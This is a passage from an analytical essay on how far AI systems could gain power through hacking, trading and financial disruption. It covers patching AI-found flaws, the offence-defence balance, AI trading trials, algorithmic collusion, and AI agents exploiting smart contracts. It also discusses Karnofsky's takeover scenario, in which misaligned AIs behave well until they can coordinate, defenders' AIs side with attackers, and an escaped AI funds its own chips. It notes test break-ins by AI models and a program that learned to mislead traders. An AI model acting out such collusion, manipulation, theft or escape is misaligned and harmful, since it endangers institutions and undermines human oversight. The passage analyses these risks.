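Only the NSA's outage clearly resulted from patching security flaws. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did not come back up as expected after staff installed the PHP patches. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it began installing over the summer, but didn't say what the fix was for. Apple blamed an internal update. The Microsoft and Apple cases show that routine changes can cause large failures, but they don't show that the rush to fix AI-discovered flaws caused these two outages. Grantham-Philips and colleagues also mention limited outages and delays elsewhere from the PHP patching.

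*NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the NSA's disruption lasted three days, with some facilities still opening late on the Friday. It apparently did no serious damage to intelligence work. The disruption came nearly four weeks after the PHP Foundation released the patch, so the agency was not patching within hours. If a well-funded agency can lose a classified network this way, we should expect hospitals and small banks to have similar trouble when they try to patch much faster.

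### Defenders have copies too

Defenders can also run many copies of the same models around the clock to search for flaws, watch for intruders and write patches. In *When machines attack*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Yong (2026) expects frontier models to help defenders find flaws, detect threats and respond to incidents faster, though the models also make sophisticated attacks cheaper.

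Defenders also have some advantages. A company can read all its own source code, while an outsider may have only the finished program. This matters less for open-source software such as PHP and Linux, which anyone can read. More importantly, a developer can search for flaws before releasing a program, when nobody else has a copy to attack. Any flaw the developer removes then has no exposure window.

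Shared software helps defenders as well as attackers, because a developer can spread the cost of one patch over many users. If finding and fixing a flaw costs $50,000 and a million organizations use the program, the fix costs five cents per organization. Each organization must also bear the cost of installing the patch, which has to be weighed against the attacker's cost of breaking into each one. This comparison is much more favourable for a phone that updates itself overnight than for a bank that needs committee approval, a test environment and a weekend shutdown.

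PHP is a good example of AI helping defenders first. In *PHP2Shell*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI says frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did. In November, Calif again used AI to help uncover a serious bug, this time in Java, another widely used programming language. Oracle, which owns Java, released an update, and US authorities urged organizations to install it at once.

### When more effort favours defence

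If attackers and defenders both get much better at finding flaws, it isn't obvious which side gains. The *offence-defence balance* compares how much an attacker must spend to succeed with how much a defender must spend to prevent it. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that this balance can change as both sides spend more, even if the ratio of their spending stays the same.

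Their model concerns zero days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the developers don't. Suppose a system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, the defender finds D, and the defender fixes everything it finds. Each flaw that the attacker finds has a chance of (N − D) ÷ N of being one that the defender missed. The expected number of usable flaws is therefore

S = A × (N − D) ÷ N

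as long as neither side finds more than N. With ten flaws, the results are:

| Flaws the defender finds | Usable flaws if the attacker makes the same effort | Usable flaws if the attacker makes four times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

As both sides search harder for flaws, the attacker gains at first because the two are unlikely to find the same ones. Later, the defender has found most of the flaws, and few are left for the attacker to find alone. Once the defender has found them all, more searching doesn't help the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to building a wall along a border. Half a wall achieves little because an army can go round it, so the second half is worth much more than the first.

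The low end of the table fits an older doubt that searching for flaws helps defenders. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that an attacker is unlikely to have found the same flaw as a defender, so fixing it hardly changes what attackers can do. If a system has 1,000 flaws and each side finds ten, the attacker can still expect to use 9.9 of its ten. Rescorla's argument may have been right for human researchers, who could examine only a small fraction of the world's code, but it fails if AI can examine nearly all of it.

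One of the model's strong assumptions is that the two sides find flaws independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would favour the defender. If both sides run the same AI model on the same program and find the same five flaws, the attacker ends up with none, compared with 2.5 in the table. The defender loses this benefit if the attacker has a better AI model.

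Another assumption is that nobody adds new flaws, but developers release new code every day, and AI now writes a lot of it. If a company introduces five flaws a month and removes four, its total number of flaws keeps growing however good its tools are. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defenders would have a decisive advantage if they could find most of their flaws faster than new ones appeared. Developers might achieve this by checking all new code with a strong model before release, but they would still have decades of old code to clean up.

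The model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. This is true only on machines that have the patch. Suppose the defender has found all ten flaws and released a patch for each, but a hospital has installed only seven. An attacker who knows all ten flaws can still use three against the hospital, and the patches help other attackers find those three. Slammer's 75,000 victims also hadn't installed an available patch. Better discovery can't bring the number of usable flaws to zero unless installation keeps up.

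It is hard to say how far along this curve the world is. The Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month of autumn 2026, and the PHP flaws had existed for more than a decade. If defenders had few serious flaws left to find, we would expect such discoveries to become rarer despite heavier searching, and there is little sign of that yet. This suggests that some of the most dangerous part of the curve may still be ahead. The argument also covers only unknown flaws in software, and even a complete search of the code would not stop an employee from giving a password to a stranger.

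### What holds defenders back

In the passage that Sotala quotes, Schneier also argues that attackers have an advantage because destroying something is easier than preventing, defending against or recovering from its destruction. An AI can speed up the defender's work without removing this difference. Deleting a hospital's records takes minutes, and restoring them takes longer even if everything goes well.

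He is right that an attacker needs to succeed only once to get into a network, but after that the defender may need to detect the attacker only once. An intruder who must take 32 steps, with a 10% chance of detection at each, has only about a 3% chance of going unnoticed. Avoiding detection was also GPT-6 Astra's weakest skill in Irregular's tests. So organizations that watch their networks closely may have an advantage over today's agents, at least if someone or something acts on the alarm. Close monitoring wouldn't help against an attack like Slammer, which didn't hide and was over in minutes.

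The ESRB lists more specific obstacles for banks, which have to keep their services running and follow formal procedures for testing changes. They also depend on suppliers who may be slow to adopt AI, and on open-source projects with too few people to fix flaws as fast as AI finds them. Smaller institutions suffer most, since the cost of specialists and security tools doesn't shrink much with a bank's size. The board expects attackers to have a "decisive" advantage in the short to medium term, though it thinks the defensive uses of AI will probably outweigh the offensive ones in the long run.

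Old equipment is the hardest to protect. The maker of a hospital scanner or a factory controller may have gone out of business, so nobody is left to write a patch. Other machines can't be updated without a long, expensive shutdown, or they run programs that don't work on newer systems. An AI might write a patch for some of these machines, but the owner would still have to trust that patch where people's lives may depend on it. Often the best defence is to disconnect the equipment from the internet or to put a newer device in front of it that filters its traffic.

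*Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Wendelborn et al., 2026), an analysis written for the European Central Bank (ECB), also argues that attackers can use cheap agents for large amounts of simple work, while defenders have to pay for the most advanced models, comply with rules on how they use them, and wait longer for decisions. According to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026), the analysis found that Chinese models had matched Anthropic's Mythos on simpler hacking tests within four months of its release in April, but that only the most advanced models could manage the harder tests.

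Defenders may not have to pay more, because they could also use cheap models for simple work, such as checking for old flaws and exposed passwords. Most of the autumn's AI-assisted attackers relied on such weaknesses. The ECB's point is stronger for rare flaws, because a bank needs to find whatever the best attacker might, while an attacker can settle for whatever a cheap model finds.

The evidence that the balance has already shifted toward attackers is also thin. The analysis uses a database of publicly reported attacks that have a political dimension or involve critical infrastructure. The database leaves out many ransomware attacks, and its managers broadened the rules for inclusion in February 2023, which may explain part of the rise since then. The analysis gives good reasons to expect attackers to gain, but its attack records are not enough to measure how much they have gained so far.

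### A head start for defenders

If attackers will soon have strong models, it makes sense to let defenders use them first. In 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak gave selected technology firms, security companies, banks and governments access to models that the public could not yet use, so that these organizations could fix flaws in important software.

The ESRB reports that access went mainly to American institutions at first and later to some in the EU, though not in every member state. By July, Anthropic had suspended access to the affected models, citing US export controls. Institutions without access still benefit when one with access fixes Linux or PHP, because they all receive the same patch. But no one else will look for flaws to fix in software that a small European bank wrote for itself.

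The results so far on finding flaws are encouraging. Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, and the PHP and Java cases show that AI-assisted researchers can get serious problems fixed before a disaster. But these cases don't show how much the restrictions on access contributed. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that helped with PHP, had been on general release since July. The attacks that a head start prevents are also hard to count.

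The value of a head start depends on how quickly defenders can find and patch flaws. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking by 4 to 7 months, so suppose defenders get five months. Developers might need two months to produce a patch, roughly the time between the alarm over PHP in August and the patch's release in October, and users might need another month to install it. Defenders would then have to find the flaw within the first two months. If producing and installing the patch took only a week, they would have nearly five months to search. Faster patching could therefore help more than a slightly longer head start.

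### Whether rival AIs would hold each other back

A broader version of the objection is that no single attacker could bring down civilization, because so many companies and governments would have their own AI. In his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky calls this a reasonable reply to many frightening stories about military technology. He thinks it fails if AIs have goals that differ from ours and are willing to coordinate against us, because the defenders' AIs would then be on the attacking side.

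Karnofsky compares hostile AIs to a population that wants to overthrow its government, which mostly avoids small, hopeless uprisings and waits until it can act together. Similarly, the AIs might behave well while people give them more and more responsibility. If they greatly outnumbered computer security workers, and could coordinate with the AIs meant to help those workers, they might be able to take over other systems, including weapons. There would probably be some warning signs, but Karnofsky doubts that people would act on them in time.

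This reply depends heavily on the AIs cooperating. Even copies of one model might not do so, and AIs from different developers have less in common. Anthropic found no sign of coordination in the four break-ins by its models. But those break-ins were accidents in tests, and AIs waiting for a better opportunity would not have shown their intentions there.

Karnofsky's reply does not apply when people attack with obedient AIs, since the defenders' AIs would be obedient too. In that case, the balance-of-power objection is fairly convincing against the risk of world domination, but much less so against the risk of a catastrophe. For example, a government's ability to strike back at whoever emptied a bank's accounts does not by itself make the bank safe.

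The right choice of model also depends on the kind of attacker. A defender facing a criminal benefits from searching its code with the same model the criminal uses, because both searches will tend to find the same flaws. But relying on that model everywhere is dangerous if the attackers are AIs, because the defender's copies might side with them. A company could reduce both risks by checking its code with the models that attackers are most likely to use and having an unrelated model watch its network.

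## What market skill can earn

The argument's second premise covers skill in markets as well as hacking. In his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky suggests that a large population of AIs with the skills of quantitative traders, who use mathematics and computers to find profitable trades, might gather huge resources quickly, though he admits that it is hard to say how quickly. Bostrom had already listed sudden wealth among the powers of a superintelligence, but Karnofsky's AIs would be only as able as people.

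AIs could make money in markets by trading better than other traders, by manipulating prices or colluding, or by stealing. Having a million copies would help with each of these less than one might expect. Stealing looks much faster than the others.

### Why a million traders don't earn a million salaries

A very good trader can earn millions of dollars a year, but a hundred copies would not earn a hundred times as much, because copies with the same skills would notice the same opportunities. Suppose a trader notices that a share worth $100 is selling for $99.90. The trader's buying pushes the price up, and when it reaches $100 the opportunity is gone. A second copy would have noticed the same share, and the two would have had to split the profit from the same ten-cent gap.

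Copies do crowd into the same trades. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes the DX Terminal Pro tournament, in which users gave real money to 3,505 AI agents to trade 12 novelty cryptocurrencies. All the agents ran the same model, and on 1 March 2026, 1,544 of them bought the same token within an hour.

An owner could reduce the crowding by giving each copy a different company to study. But the world has only about 50,000 listed companies, so a million copies would still average 20 per company. Other traders have AI too. *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, reviewed by Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, found that language models could predict the next day's returns from news headlines, but that the predictions lost power as more people used such models.

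### How an order moves the price

Even a trader with no competitors can't put unlimited money into a good idea, because of *price impact*, the movement of the price against a trader that the trader's own orders cause. A simple rule describes it well in many markets:

impact ≈ daily volatility × √(order ÷ daily volume)

Daily volatility is the size of a typical day's price change, and daily volume is the value of everything traded that day. The full rule also multiplies by a constant, which we can leave out because it is usually close to one.

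Suppose a share has a daily volatility of 2%, people trade $1 billion of it a day, and an AI correctly predicts that its price will rise by 0.1%. If the AI buys $2.5 million, or 0.25% of the daily volume, its own buying raises the price by 2% × √0.0025, which is 0.1%. That is the whole predicted rise, so buying any more would lose money.

The AI bought most of its shares before the price had risen that far. If the price follows the same curve while the order goes through, the AI pays two thirds of the full impact on average and keeps a third of its edge. That comes to about $830. More generally,

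largest profit = daily volume × edge³ ÷ (3 × daily volatility²)

An AI with twice the edge could make eight times as much. Adding copies doesn't increase profit unless they find more or better edges. An AI that found a 0.1% edge in 1,000 such shares every trading day would make about $210 million a year before fees. This would be an excellent business, but finding that many edges every day is very hard.

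Copies that don't coordinate can do worse than a single trader. If four of them each buy $2.5 million of the share, they raise its price by 0.2% and pay an average of 0.13% extra for a gain of 0.1%, so together they lose about $3,300. This assumes the rule applies to their combined order, as *Co-impact* (2018) found for institutional investors. It also found the rule works fairly well for orders between about 0.1% and 10% of daily volume, and both examples are within that range.

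*The "double" square-root law* (2025) calls the square-root rule one of the most robust empirical regularities of the last 30 years, and *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024) tested it across the whole Tokyo Stock Exchange. Traders can't avoid it by splitting a large order into small pieces, because it already describes orders split this way. Economists disagree about the cause, as *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) points out. But when the "double" study shuffled the identities of the traders in the Tokyo data to create artificial large orders, these had the same impact as real ones. This suggests that impact comes from the trading itself and not from what the trader knows, in which case greater intelligence will not remove it.

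### What the best human traders earn

The Medallion fund, which Renaissance Technologies runs for its own staff, has perhaps the best record of any investment fund. By Gregory Zuckerman's account in *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), it returned about 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018 and made more than $100 billion. Yet its managers have kept it at around $10 billion by paying out the profits, because they doubt that their methods would work as well with more money. A likely reason is price impact, which *Agent-based models for latent liquidity and concave price impact* (2013) describes as the dominant cost for trading firms once they manage substantial sums.

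An AI that started with $1 million and matched Medallion's average return every year would need nearly 14 years to reach $1 billion. Its money might grow faster at first, since small orders hardly move prices, but even the 14-year pace would require doing as well as the most successful fund in history.

The sums are larger with more capital. The trading firm Jane Street took in about $20 billion from trading in 2024, but it also has thousands of staff, tens of billions of dollars of its own capital, fast connections to exchanges and long relationships with other firms. Karnofsky's AIs might have its traders' skills without any of these, and we shouldn't assume that the skills alone account for most of the income.

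### How AI traders have done

AIs have mostly done badly in recent trials. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to bet on real events through the exchange Kalshi, and later had them bet through another exchange, Polymarket. Barton and colleagues followed DX Terminal Pro and a later group of agents, DXAP, which traded cryptocurrency futures mostly with simulated money. Ren and colleagues report a test called DeepFund. *AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026) describes a Tsinghua University experiment in which models picked Chinese shares using past data, with the companies' identities hidden.

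| Trial | Length | Result for the AIs | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | 57 days | All six lost between 16.0% and 30.8% | – |
| Polymarket | about 4 weeks | Average loss of 1.1% | – |
| DX Terminal Pro | 21 days | Median account lost about half; 16.2% made a profit | – |
| DXAP | one week in August 2026 | 15% of agents ahead | 53% of ordinary traders ahead |
| DeepFund | 24 trading days | One of nine models made money | S&P 500 index fell 6.9% |
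| Tsinghua | January 2024 to April 2026 | Best model gained 85.3%, worst lost 24.2% | CSI 300 index gained 36.9% |

Fees explain some of the losses. Every trade in DX Terminal Pro cost 2.3%, so an agent that made ten purchases and ten sales would have lost 37% even if prices never moved. But the DXAP agents lost money even when Barton and colleagues removed fees from the calculation, in a simulation that favored them by ignoring price impact. The agents also managed risk badly. The typical agent took positions worth five times the money it put up, whether the market was calm or volatile.

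More careful models might not have done much better. Barton and colleagues gave several leading models 416 real situations from the DXAP records and found no statistically clear difference in the quality of the models' decisions. In Prediction Arena, models that did more research didn't earn more. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026), based on a contest in US shares with simulated money that began in November 2025, concluded that a model can explain finance well and still trade poorly.

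The Tsinghua result is the most favourable to AI, since the best model gained more than twice as much as the index over more than two years. But the test included several models, so one might have done very well by luck, and nobody knew beforehand which to back. Tests on past data have also been unreliable. A model's training data may include how a share later performed, which is why the Tsinghua researchers hid the companies' names. Ren and colleagues report that, in one set of trading agents, returns relative to risk fell by 51 to 62% once the test moved past the end of the model's training data. Another study extended earlier tests to 20 years and more than 100 shares, and most of the advantage disappeared.

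None of this proves that AI can't trade. Firms such as Renaissance have used specialised learning programs profitably for years, whereas the trials tested general-purpose models and often gave them little more than web search and a notebook. The trials were short and all ended before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. A stronger model might build a specialised trading program instead of choosing each trade itself. But there is no good evidence yet that a general-purpose model has the trading skill Karnofsky assumes, though there is plenty of evidence for comparable skill in hacking.

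### Collusion without an agreement

If competition removes most of the profit, traders could earn more by competing less. Suppose two traders know that an asset is worth $12 more than its current price, and that each unit bought raises the price by $1, a simpler rule for price impact that economic models often use. If they compete, each buys four units and the price rises by $8, leaving a profit of $4 per unit, or $16 each. If each buys only three, the price rises by $6, leaving a profit of $6 per unit, or $18 each.

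But each trader has a reason to cheat on this arrangement. A trader who buys 4.5 units while the other buys 3 makes $20.25 and leaves the other with $13.50. Economists therefore expect collusion to last only if traders can notice cheating and punish it, usually by trading aggressively for a while.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether simple learning programs would collude. In their main simulations, two programs received an asset's value and repeatedly traded it alongside participants who lacked that information. Each program kept a score for every possible order in every situation, updated the score based on the resulting profit, and increasingly placed the order with the highest score. The programs could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate.

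The two programs still earned more than competing traders would, for one of two reasons. When there was little random trading, each program could use the last price to detect whether something unusual had happened. After a large enough price movement, both traded aggressively for about two rounds and then returned to restraint, much as if they were punishing a cheat. Their profits in this setting were about 10% above the competitive level. When the researchers hid the last price from the programs, the extra profit disappeared.

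When there was a lot of random trading, the programs learned restraint by mistake, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". A large order that was unlucky got a very low score, so the program stopped trying large orders and never learned that they were usually profitable. Because both programs made this mistake, both earned more.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires agreement or intent. That matters to a court deciding whether anyone broke the law, but the programs make the same money whether or not their behavior counts as collusion.

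Whether real traders would behave this way is more important. The simulations took between about 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. At one round a second, day and night, that is between eight months and nearly 1,600 years. Firms could train their programs in a simulator, but the programs would face different rivals in the real market. Dou and colleagues describe the work as a qualitative proof of concept. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), which studies competition between AI-run firms, notes that critics see little evidence of systematic collusion outside such experiments, and that collusion weakens as the number of firms grows.

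Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested directly whether traders punish a rival that cheats. They copied a running simulated market, forced one trader in the copy to cheat, and compared the other trader's behavior in the two versions. The traders were learning programs like those of Dou and colleagues, and they had moved 86% of the way from competitive trading to cartel trading. The other trader didn't react at all, and the one that cheated made more money. Dou and colleagues would predict much the same, because their punishing strategy also requires many investors who trade without regard to information, and Tran and Yu's basic market has none. Still, restraint that nobody enforces should disappear as soon as one firm tries larger orders. Tran and Yu also tested GPT-5.5, a far more capable system, and it traded at close to the competitive level.

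Accidental restraint could last longer in real markets. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that agents running the same underlying model may share their errors. If most firms bought their trading agents from two or three suppliers, those agents might all avoid large orders for the same bad reason.

Collusion still wouldn't make Karnofsky's AIs enormously rich. In the example above, a single trader with no rival would buy six units and make $36, the same as the two colluding traders make together. A thousand colluding traders would also make $36 between them. Copies with one owner don't even need to learn to collude, because the owner can tell them to act as one trader.

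### Manipulation and stolen news

A trader can also make money by misleading others. In one simulation that Ren and colleagues describe, a learning program controlled a language model that posted on a social network. The program learned to mislead a second trader that bought and sold according to the mood of the posts, and this raised the program's profit by about 50%. Real traders may be harder to fool than one simple program, and exchanges and regulators look for manipulation. But many copies of an AI would be useful for misleading traders, since they could pose as many different people.

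Hacking can provide an edge that no analyst could find. In 2015, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged a group with stealing company earnings announcements from newswires and trading on them before publication. The SEC put the profits at more than $100 million over five years. By the square-root rule, a trader who knows that a share will rise by 0.5% can make 125 times as much profit as one who knows that it will rise by 0.1%, so a few stolen announcements might be worth more than a lot of clever analysis. AIs with expert hacking skill could presumably do this on a larger scale, though investigators look for people who regularly trade just before surprising news.

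### Stealing from blockchain contracts

An AI that can break into systems might steal money instead of trading for it. The best measurements of how much it could steal come from smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold cryptocurrency and pay it out automatically, without an employee's approval. Anyone can read their code, and researchers can test a theft on a simulated copy to see exactly how much it would have yielded.

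In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic, published SCONE-bench, a benchmark of 405 smart contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. Each AI agent had an hour to find the flaw in a contract and write a program that stole from it. Ten models together succeeded on 207 contracts, stealing a simulated total of $550.1 million.

Many of those attacks were public before the models' training ended, so the models might have remembered them. On contracts that attackers exploited later, three models succeeded in 19 cases, or about 56%, and took up to $4.6 million. Two flaws accounted for 92% of that sum. An attack's yield depended mainly on how much money the contract held, and little on how complicated the flaw was.

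These results overstate what an attacker would earn, because every contract in the benchmark had a flaw that someone had already exploited. Xiao and colleagues therefore also tested the models on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, which showed that automated theft could be profitable, though the profit here was only $218.

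Other people were looking for the same flaws. Four days after the agents found one of them, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. A well-meaning hacker used the other to withdraw the money at risk and return it to its owners. Once someone has emptied a contract, a second thief with the same exploit gets nothing.

By May 2026, the sums were larger. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested models on 12 contracts that attackers had exploited since the start of the year. Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million in simulation, $15 million more than the next best model. They estimated that the newest models' revenue was doubling every 0.7 months.

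That trend can't last, because it would turn $35 million into more than $5 trillion within a year, far more than all such contracts hold. This test used only contracts with known flaws, so it doesn't measure how much Mythos Preview would earn after paying to search for new flaws. The search is probably much more profitable than it was for GPT-5, because newer models find more flaws, but contract owners can run the same search before they put any money in.

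Human thieves have stolen far more than $35 million at once. An attacker took over $120 million from the trading application Balancer in November 2025. In February of that year, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. Ordinary banks are harder to rob on this scale because people can stop or reverse a transfer. In 2016, hackers tried to move nearly $1 billion out of Bangladesh's central bank and got away with $81 million. Stolen cryptocurrency is also hard to spend, since the public record shows where it goes and exchanges may freeze it.

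### How much money would be enough

An AI system that traded as well as a strong investment fund could earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and one that matched the largest trading firms could perhaps earn tens of billions. But either would need years or a lot of starting capital, and the general-purpose models in recent trials mostly lost money. Collusion could protect some of those profits from competition but wouldn't add a new source of wealth. Market manipulation and trading on stolen news might bring in tens or hundreds of millions before someone noticed. Theft could plausibly bring in tens of millions within weeks, and occasionally a billion or more, although the thief might be able to spend only part of it.

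A hacking campaign would require far less than a billion dollars. At the prices in AISI's tests, a million dollars would pay for thousands of break-ins, and a criminal could start with a few thousand and fund later attacks with the proceeds of earlier ones. So a system could be dangerous without any market skill.

Karnofsky's larger scenario is more expensive. He thinks a "relatively modest" amount of property, safe from shutdown, could house a huge population of AIs. But if a million copies need 330,000 to 500,000 chips, as imec's tests suggest, the hardware alone would cost about $10 billion to $15 billion at $30,000 a chip. That is several times the largest theft on record and about what the most successful trading firms earn in a good year. An AI company or a large state could already afford it. An AI that escaped with nothing would probably need many years of very successful trading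 or someone rich to help it.

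## How failures spread through banks and markets

An attacker could damage the financial system without making money, so the limits on what an AI could earn by trading don't protect it. Markets and banks have broken down within minutes or days because of ordinary errors and fear, with no AI involved. People then undid much of the damage, partly because money and shares are mostly records, which people can correct.

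### Why finance can fail faster than people can act

Computer programs place most of the orders in large stock markets, and many of them respond to price changes automatically. A falling price may lead one program to sell, which pushes the price down further and leads another to sell. This can repeat many times before anyone works out what is happening.

Borrowed money makes the selling worse. Suppose a fund has $10 million of its own, borrows $90 million and buys $100 million of shares. If the shares fall by 5%, the fund has lost half its own money. If its lender lets it borrow at most nine times its own money, it must now sell $45 million of shares, nearly half of what it holds, to cut its debt to $45 million. Those sales may force other funds to sell too. The Financial Stability Board (2026), which monitors risks to the global financial system for the G20 countries, warned in August that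 investors were borrowing more to buy shares and that this could amplify a future fall.

Banks have a different weakness because depositors can ask for their money at any time but borrowers repay slowly. A bank might owe its depositors $100 million and hold $20 million in cash, plus loans that will bring in $85 million if it waits but only $60 million if it sells them today. The bank can pay everyone eventually, but if everyone asks today, it can raise only $80 million, and the last people in the queue get nothing. A depositor who expects the others to withdraw therefore has good reason to withdraw first, even from a sound bank.

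Shared suppliers can make many firms fail together. Suppose each of 100 banks has a 1% chance of being offline on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more banks are offline on the same day is less than one in ten million. But if the banks all depend on one cloud company, and it fails on 1% of days, all 100 go offline together about once every three months.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

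On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American shares lost close to $1 trillion in value and regained most of it in about half an hour. In a joint report that September, two US regulators, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traced the crash largely to one big sale. At 2:32 p.m., an investment company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that set the rate of selling at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

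Fast trading firms bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The reselling raised the volume, so the program sold faster, even though there were few new buyers who wanted to keep the contracts. For example, if volume rose from 10,000 to 40,000 contracts a minute, the program would increase its own sales from 900 to 3,600 a minute.

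At 2:45:28, the exchange's computers paused trading in the contract for five seconds. The price stopped falling and soon began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling because firms that normally bought them had switched off their programs. Some shares in large companies sold for a cent, and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m., and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below their level a few minutes earlier.

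People still disagree about the cause. The exchange objected that the big sale was only 1.3% of the day's volume in that contract. In 2016, Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, pleaded guilty to placing large orders he meant to cancel. US prosecutors said his orders had contributed to the crash, but he was trying to make money, and nobody seems to have intended a crash. The episode is good evidence that automated traders can run out of buyers within minutes, and also evidence that prices can recover almost as quickly if nothing has happened to the companies.

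### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of American shares until 1 August 2012, when a mistake in its own software nearly destroyed it. According to a 2013 SEC order, a technician had copied new code to only seven of the firm's eight servers. The eighth still had an old function, unused since 2003, and the new code reused the signal that switched this function on.

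When the market opened, the old function began sending orders and kept sending them after it had bought or sold enough. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

Knight's system sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and the staff didn't act on them. Once trading had begun, they tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers then began to malfunction in the same way. Because the staff had misunderstood the problem, acting faster might have caused this extra damage sooner.

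The exchanges cancelled trades in only six of the stocks. Investors put $400 million into Knight within days, so it survived for a few months before a competitor took it over in 2013. Most of the money it lost went to other traders, and trading continued in the rest of the market. Software can therefore ruin a large financial firm in less than an hour without causing a wider crisis.

### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

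Silicon Valley Bank held about $175 billion of deposits at the end of 2022, mostly from technology companies and their investors. It had bought many long-term bonds when interest rates were low, and these lost value when rates rose. About 94% of its deposits were above the $250,000 federal insurance limit, so its customers could lose a lot of money if it failed.

On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed to raise more than $2 billion. Investors warned the companies they funded, often by phone message or on social media. The next day, customers withdrew about $42 billion and asked to withdraw another $100 billion the following morning, which together made up about 85% of the bank's deposits. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March. By comparison, Washington Mutual's customers withdrew about $17 billion over ten days before it failed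 in 2008.

Signature Bank in New York failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank, and First Republic, a larger bank, failed on 1 May. Online banking made it easy to withdraw money from Silicon Valley Bank, but the run depended at least as much on who its customers were. Many of them knew each other, heard the same news and had uninsured deposits. They also had good reason to worry, because the bank's losses were real. The run is therefore weaker evidence that a false rumour could bring down a healthy bank.

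### An attack on many firms or a shared supplier

AI could set off similar failures through cyberattacks, though they might not be much worse than the ones people have already caused. In January 2023, criminals attacked ION, a company whose software many brokers used to process futures trades. The attack affected 42 of its customers, and some had to process trades by hand. An American regulator had to delay its weekly report on the market, but the market stayed open.

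According to the ESRB, past cyberattacks on finance have mostly harmed one institution at a time because attacks rarely succeeded, seldom overlapped and cost a lot to coordinate. Cheap AI agents could weaken all three protections. The ESRB says attackers might hit so many institutions separately that the financial system can't absorb the disruptions, or they might find a flaw in software or a supplier that many institutions share.

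Exchanges and the companies that settle payments are especially hard to replace. Customers of a small bank that goes offline can use another bank if they have a second account, but brokers have no alternative if the only company that settles their country's share trades goes offline.

A supplier that discovers an intruder might also deliberately disconnect all its customers until it knows that the system is safe. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, mentions both attacks and these precautionary shutdowns as ways to disrupt many firms at once. An attacker might therefore do considerable damage just by being detected in the systems of a supplier that many firms use.

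### Similar models that trade alike

On 16 November 2026, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in a speech in Milan that AI could also make traders behave too much alike. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs as ECB Flags Market* (2026) gives his reasoning. If traders rely on a few models trained on overlapping data, the models may respond to news in similar ways. If those models share a flaw, or someone feeds them false information, the error could affect a whole market instead of one firm.

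Barr said that traders did not yet widely use generative AI to trade on its own, so this scenario is hypothetical. He also said that programs might learn to manipulate markets or collude, as some do in simulations. There is older evidence that trouble can spread among funds with similar strategies. In August 2007, several hedge funds that used mathematical models lost large sums over three days, although the overall stock market was fairly calm. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo concluded that one fund had probably sold its shares in a hurry, which lowered the prices of shares that funds with similar models also held. Those funds then sold too. Prices rebounded on the fourth day, too late to help funds that had already sold.

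False information has moved markets as well. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured the president. The S&P 500 companies lost about $136 billion in value within minutes and regained it minutes later, when people learned the report was false. An attacker with AI could invent more convincing stories and support them with fake pictures and witnesses, though traders might also use AI to check them.

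More direct evidence that AI traders can crowd into the same trade comes from the tournament in which 1,544 AI agents bought the same novelty token within an hour. But those agents all ran the same model and traded in a tiny market. Professional firms use different data, limits and strategies even if they buy the same model. Nobody knows how much of that variety would remain if AI did most of the trading.

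### Agents that move deposits

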